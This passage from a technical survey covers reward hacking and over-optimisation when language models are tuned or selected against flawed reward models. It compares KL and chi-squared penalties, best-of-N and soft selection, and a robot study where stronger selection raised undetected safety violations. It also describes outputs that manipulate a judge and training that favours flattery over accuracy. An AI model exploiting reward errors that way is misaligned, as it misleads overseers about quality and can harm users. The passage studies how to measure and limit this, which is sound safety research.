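To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The rewards for the Llama text looked roughly like a bell curve. One result for the random tokens was ambiguous, but it was also compatible with light tails.

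They then searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. The best one scored about 1.9 units above the chat model's average, but the chat model was so unlikely to write it that producing it 1 percent of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 nats. That would raise the average reward by about 0.02 units, far less than conditioning achieves with the same divergence. The search found no exploits that require little divergence, but it covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it does not rule out worse ones.

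In theory, more optimisation should keep helping if errors are light-tailed, but in experiments it often doesn't. Kwa and colleagues think the reason is that errors depend on utility. In their example, rewards are accurate except on mediocre outputs, those with utility between −1 and 1, where the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 2. The reward is then right on average at every level of utility. But an output with a reward of 10 is almost certainly a mediocre one with an error of at least 9, so high reward thresholds never yield a utility much above 1.

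This dependence seems the more realistic danger. When text manipulates a judge, for example, the error in its score is high because of the manipulation, not by independent chance. A bounded reward would prevent heavy tails, but Kwa and colleagues note that it can also distort the task. A trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

### Penalising rare outputs more heavily

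Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL penalties are too weak to prevent over-optimisation, in which true quality falls while the proxy reward rises. They change one line of a standard method for fine-tuning on human preferences so that it also penalises the chi-squared divergence, which increases much faster than the KL divergence when a model shifts probability to rare outputs. The chi-squared divergence also appears in Russo's analysis of success conditioning.

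The argument rests on an inequality. Let C be the average, over the new policy's outputs, of their probability under the new policy divided by their probability under the original. Then

average error under the new policy ≤ √( C · mean squared error under the original )

For a model that always produces the one-in-a-million exploit, C is a million. The mean squared error under the original model is 0.000001 · 10², or 0.0001. The right side is therefore √100, or 10, which is exactly the exploit's error. C is one plus the chi-squared divergence, so limiting that divergence limits how much error the new model can exploit.

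Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the penalty without any training. With a penalty of β times half the chi-squared divergence, the best distribution is

p(x) = p₀(x) · max( 0, (r(x) − λ) / β )

where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. The weight increases in a straight line with the reward instead of exponentially. Their algorithm draws many outputs to estimate λ, then draws more and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight.

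For the delivery plans at β = 0.5, the exploit has a probability of 0.00002, compared with 0.99 under the exponential. The average true value is only 0.21, so this setting is very conservative. At β = 0.01, the exploit's probability is 0.0008 and the average true value rises to 3.00. The exploit's probability reaches 0.5 only when β falls to about 0.000014.

This safe range is much wider, but the guarantee depends on the mean squared error under the original model, which is hard to measure when the worst errors are rare. A developer who checks 10,000 outputs has a 99 percent chance of missing the exploit and measuring an error of zero. The chi-squared penalty also suppresses rare plans whether or not they are exploits, so it would suppress the one-in-a-million plan just as strongly if that plan really were worth 10.

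### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the classic experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model to measure true quality and trained proxy reward models on its preferences. One method they tested, best-of-N, samples N outputs and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. As N increased, true quality first rose and then fell. It could also fall when reinforcement learning moved the model too far from the original.

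Huang, Block and colleagues prove that best-of-N can behave this way. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the reward it loses compared with a good policy is at most

C / N + √N · ε

where ε is the square root of the mean squared error and C now describes the good policy. More samples make it likelier that a good answer is among them, which shrinks the first term, but they also include more outputs with large errors. Even at the best N, the loss can be of the order of ε^(2/3), while the chi-squared method achieves ε. For an ε of 0.001, that is 0.01 against 0.001.

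In their tests on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while the accuracy of the chi-squared method did not decline. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) finds the same rise and fall for best-of-N on the same problems. Its own method, which also treats uncertain rewards pessimistically, keeps improving as N grows.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, test soft best-of-N, which samples N outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(proxy reward/temperature). They collected 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy accurate except in the top 5 percent of scores, where a higher proxy reward meant a lower true reward. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-N at the best temperature earned about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-N.

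Finding the best temperature requires knowing the true reward for some outputs. At that temperature, true reward and proxy reward are uncorrelated among the selected outputs, since beyond that point a higher proxy reward goes with a lower true reward. If the proxy is wrong throughout, it is best to ignore it and use the original model.

Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem that any bounded true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger, but it is false as stated. If it were true, the best setting would be easy to find. Suppose outputs have a true reward of 1 if their proxy score is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and 0 otherwise. The expected true reward of best-of-N is then 0.40 with one sample, 0.61 with three, 0.05 with fifty and 0.63 with a thousand, so it rises, falls and rises again. The theorem needs a further assumption about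 how the proxy fails. Without one, a developer who sees quality fall cannot be sure that it will keep falling.

### A robot with a faulty simulator

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem in simulated robots. A policy proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a simulator scored each for safety and progress. The team added one of three errors to the simulator: noisy object positions, an arm that responded too weakly to commands, or an arm that responded too strongly. They ran 60 tasks ten times with each error.

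Selection still helped overall. Increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 raised the share of tasks the robot completed safely from 43.8 to 47.0 percent, about half the improvement an accurate simulator gave. But results got worse in some groups of tasks. In one group involving simulated human hands, with an arm that responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82 to 70 percent as the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75. The team chose such examples to show the effect, and this one is based on 50 runs per setting.

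Increasing the number of candidates also increased the number of undetected safety violations. In a set of saved decisions with noisy positions, the team considered only movements that the simulator predicted to be safe. The number of selected movements that broke a safety rule rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. A hard safety condition could not remove these movements because the simulator had already predicted that they were safe.

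Khattar and colleagues then replaced the best of 75 with soft selection. For each error, the table shows percentages of runs at the setting they highlight.

| Error in the simulator | Safe completion, best of 75 | Safe completion, soft | Violations, best of 75 | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7 | 53.0 | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8 | 52.2 | 9.5 | 7.2 |
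| Noisy positions | 44.5 | 45.8 | 9.8 | 8.2 |

The team tried four temperatures on the same tasks, so the highlighted settings probably make soft selection look somewhat better than it is. No single temperature was best for every error and both measures. Avoiding simulator errors cannot explain the whole gain, because taking the best of 75 with an accurate simulator gave only 49.8 percent safe completion, less than soft selection achieved with two of the faulty simulators. The score covers only the next five control steps, so even with an accurate simulator it is a proxy for finishing the task safely.

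### Is a posterior worse than picking the best sample?

Some alignment researchers argue that a model fine-tuned with a KL penalty should be no more likely to exploit a flawed reward than best-of-N sampling. Both start from the original model and favour outputs with high rewards, so any difference must come from the details of the reward and its errors.

A result by Khalaf and colleagues supports this. They replace each reward with its percentile among the original model's outputs and draw the number of samples from a Poisson distribution. Best-of-N then comes within 0.007 nats of the exponential posterior with the same average reward.

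For the delivery plans, with percentiles between 0 and 1 and a temperature of 0.01, the exponential posterior gives the exploit a probability of 0.0001, and the average true value of a plan is 1.90. Picking the best of 100 plans gives the same probability and average.

But this agreement depends on using percentiles, which place the exploit just above the good plans. Its raw score is 7 units higher than theirs. Best-of-N uses only the ranking, so it gives the same result either way, and with 100 samples the exploit's probability cannot exceed 0.0001. Weighting by the exponential of the raw score has no such limit and gives the exploit a probability of 0.99 at temperature 0.5. The claim is right for ranks, or for rewards with a low enough cap, but wrong for raw rewards with large errors. Soft best-of-N still limits the exploit's probability when it uses raw rewards, because it selects only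 from the sampled outputs.

Critics of fine-tuning also object that training changes what the model does, while filtering only chooses among its outputs. Suppose accuracy and flattery both make a reply more persuasive, and the reward measures only persuasiveness. If the two vary independently and by equal amounts, filtering for persuasive replies raises both. Now suppose training can only shift effort between them, and a unit of effort adds 2 to persuasiveness if it goes to accuracy and 3 if it goes to flattery. Training then puts all the effort into flattery.

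The exact posterior would have raised accuracy too, so this failure comes from the approximation. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure from choosing the wrong target. The example assumes that the model cannot become both more accurate and more flattering, which may not be true of a large network. Still, showing that the posterior is safe would not show that a model trained to approximate it is safe.
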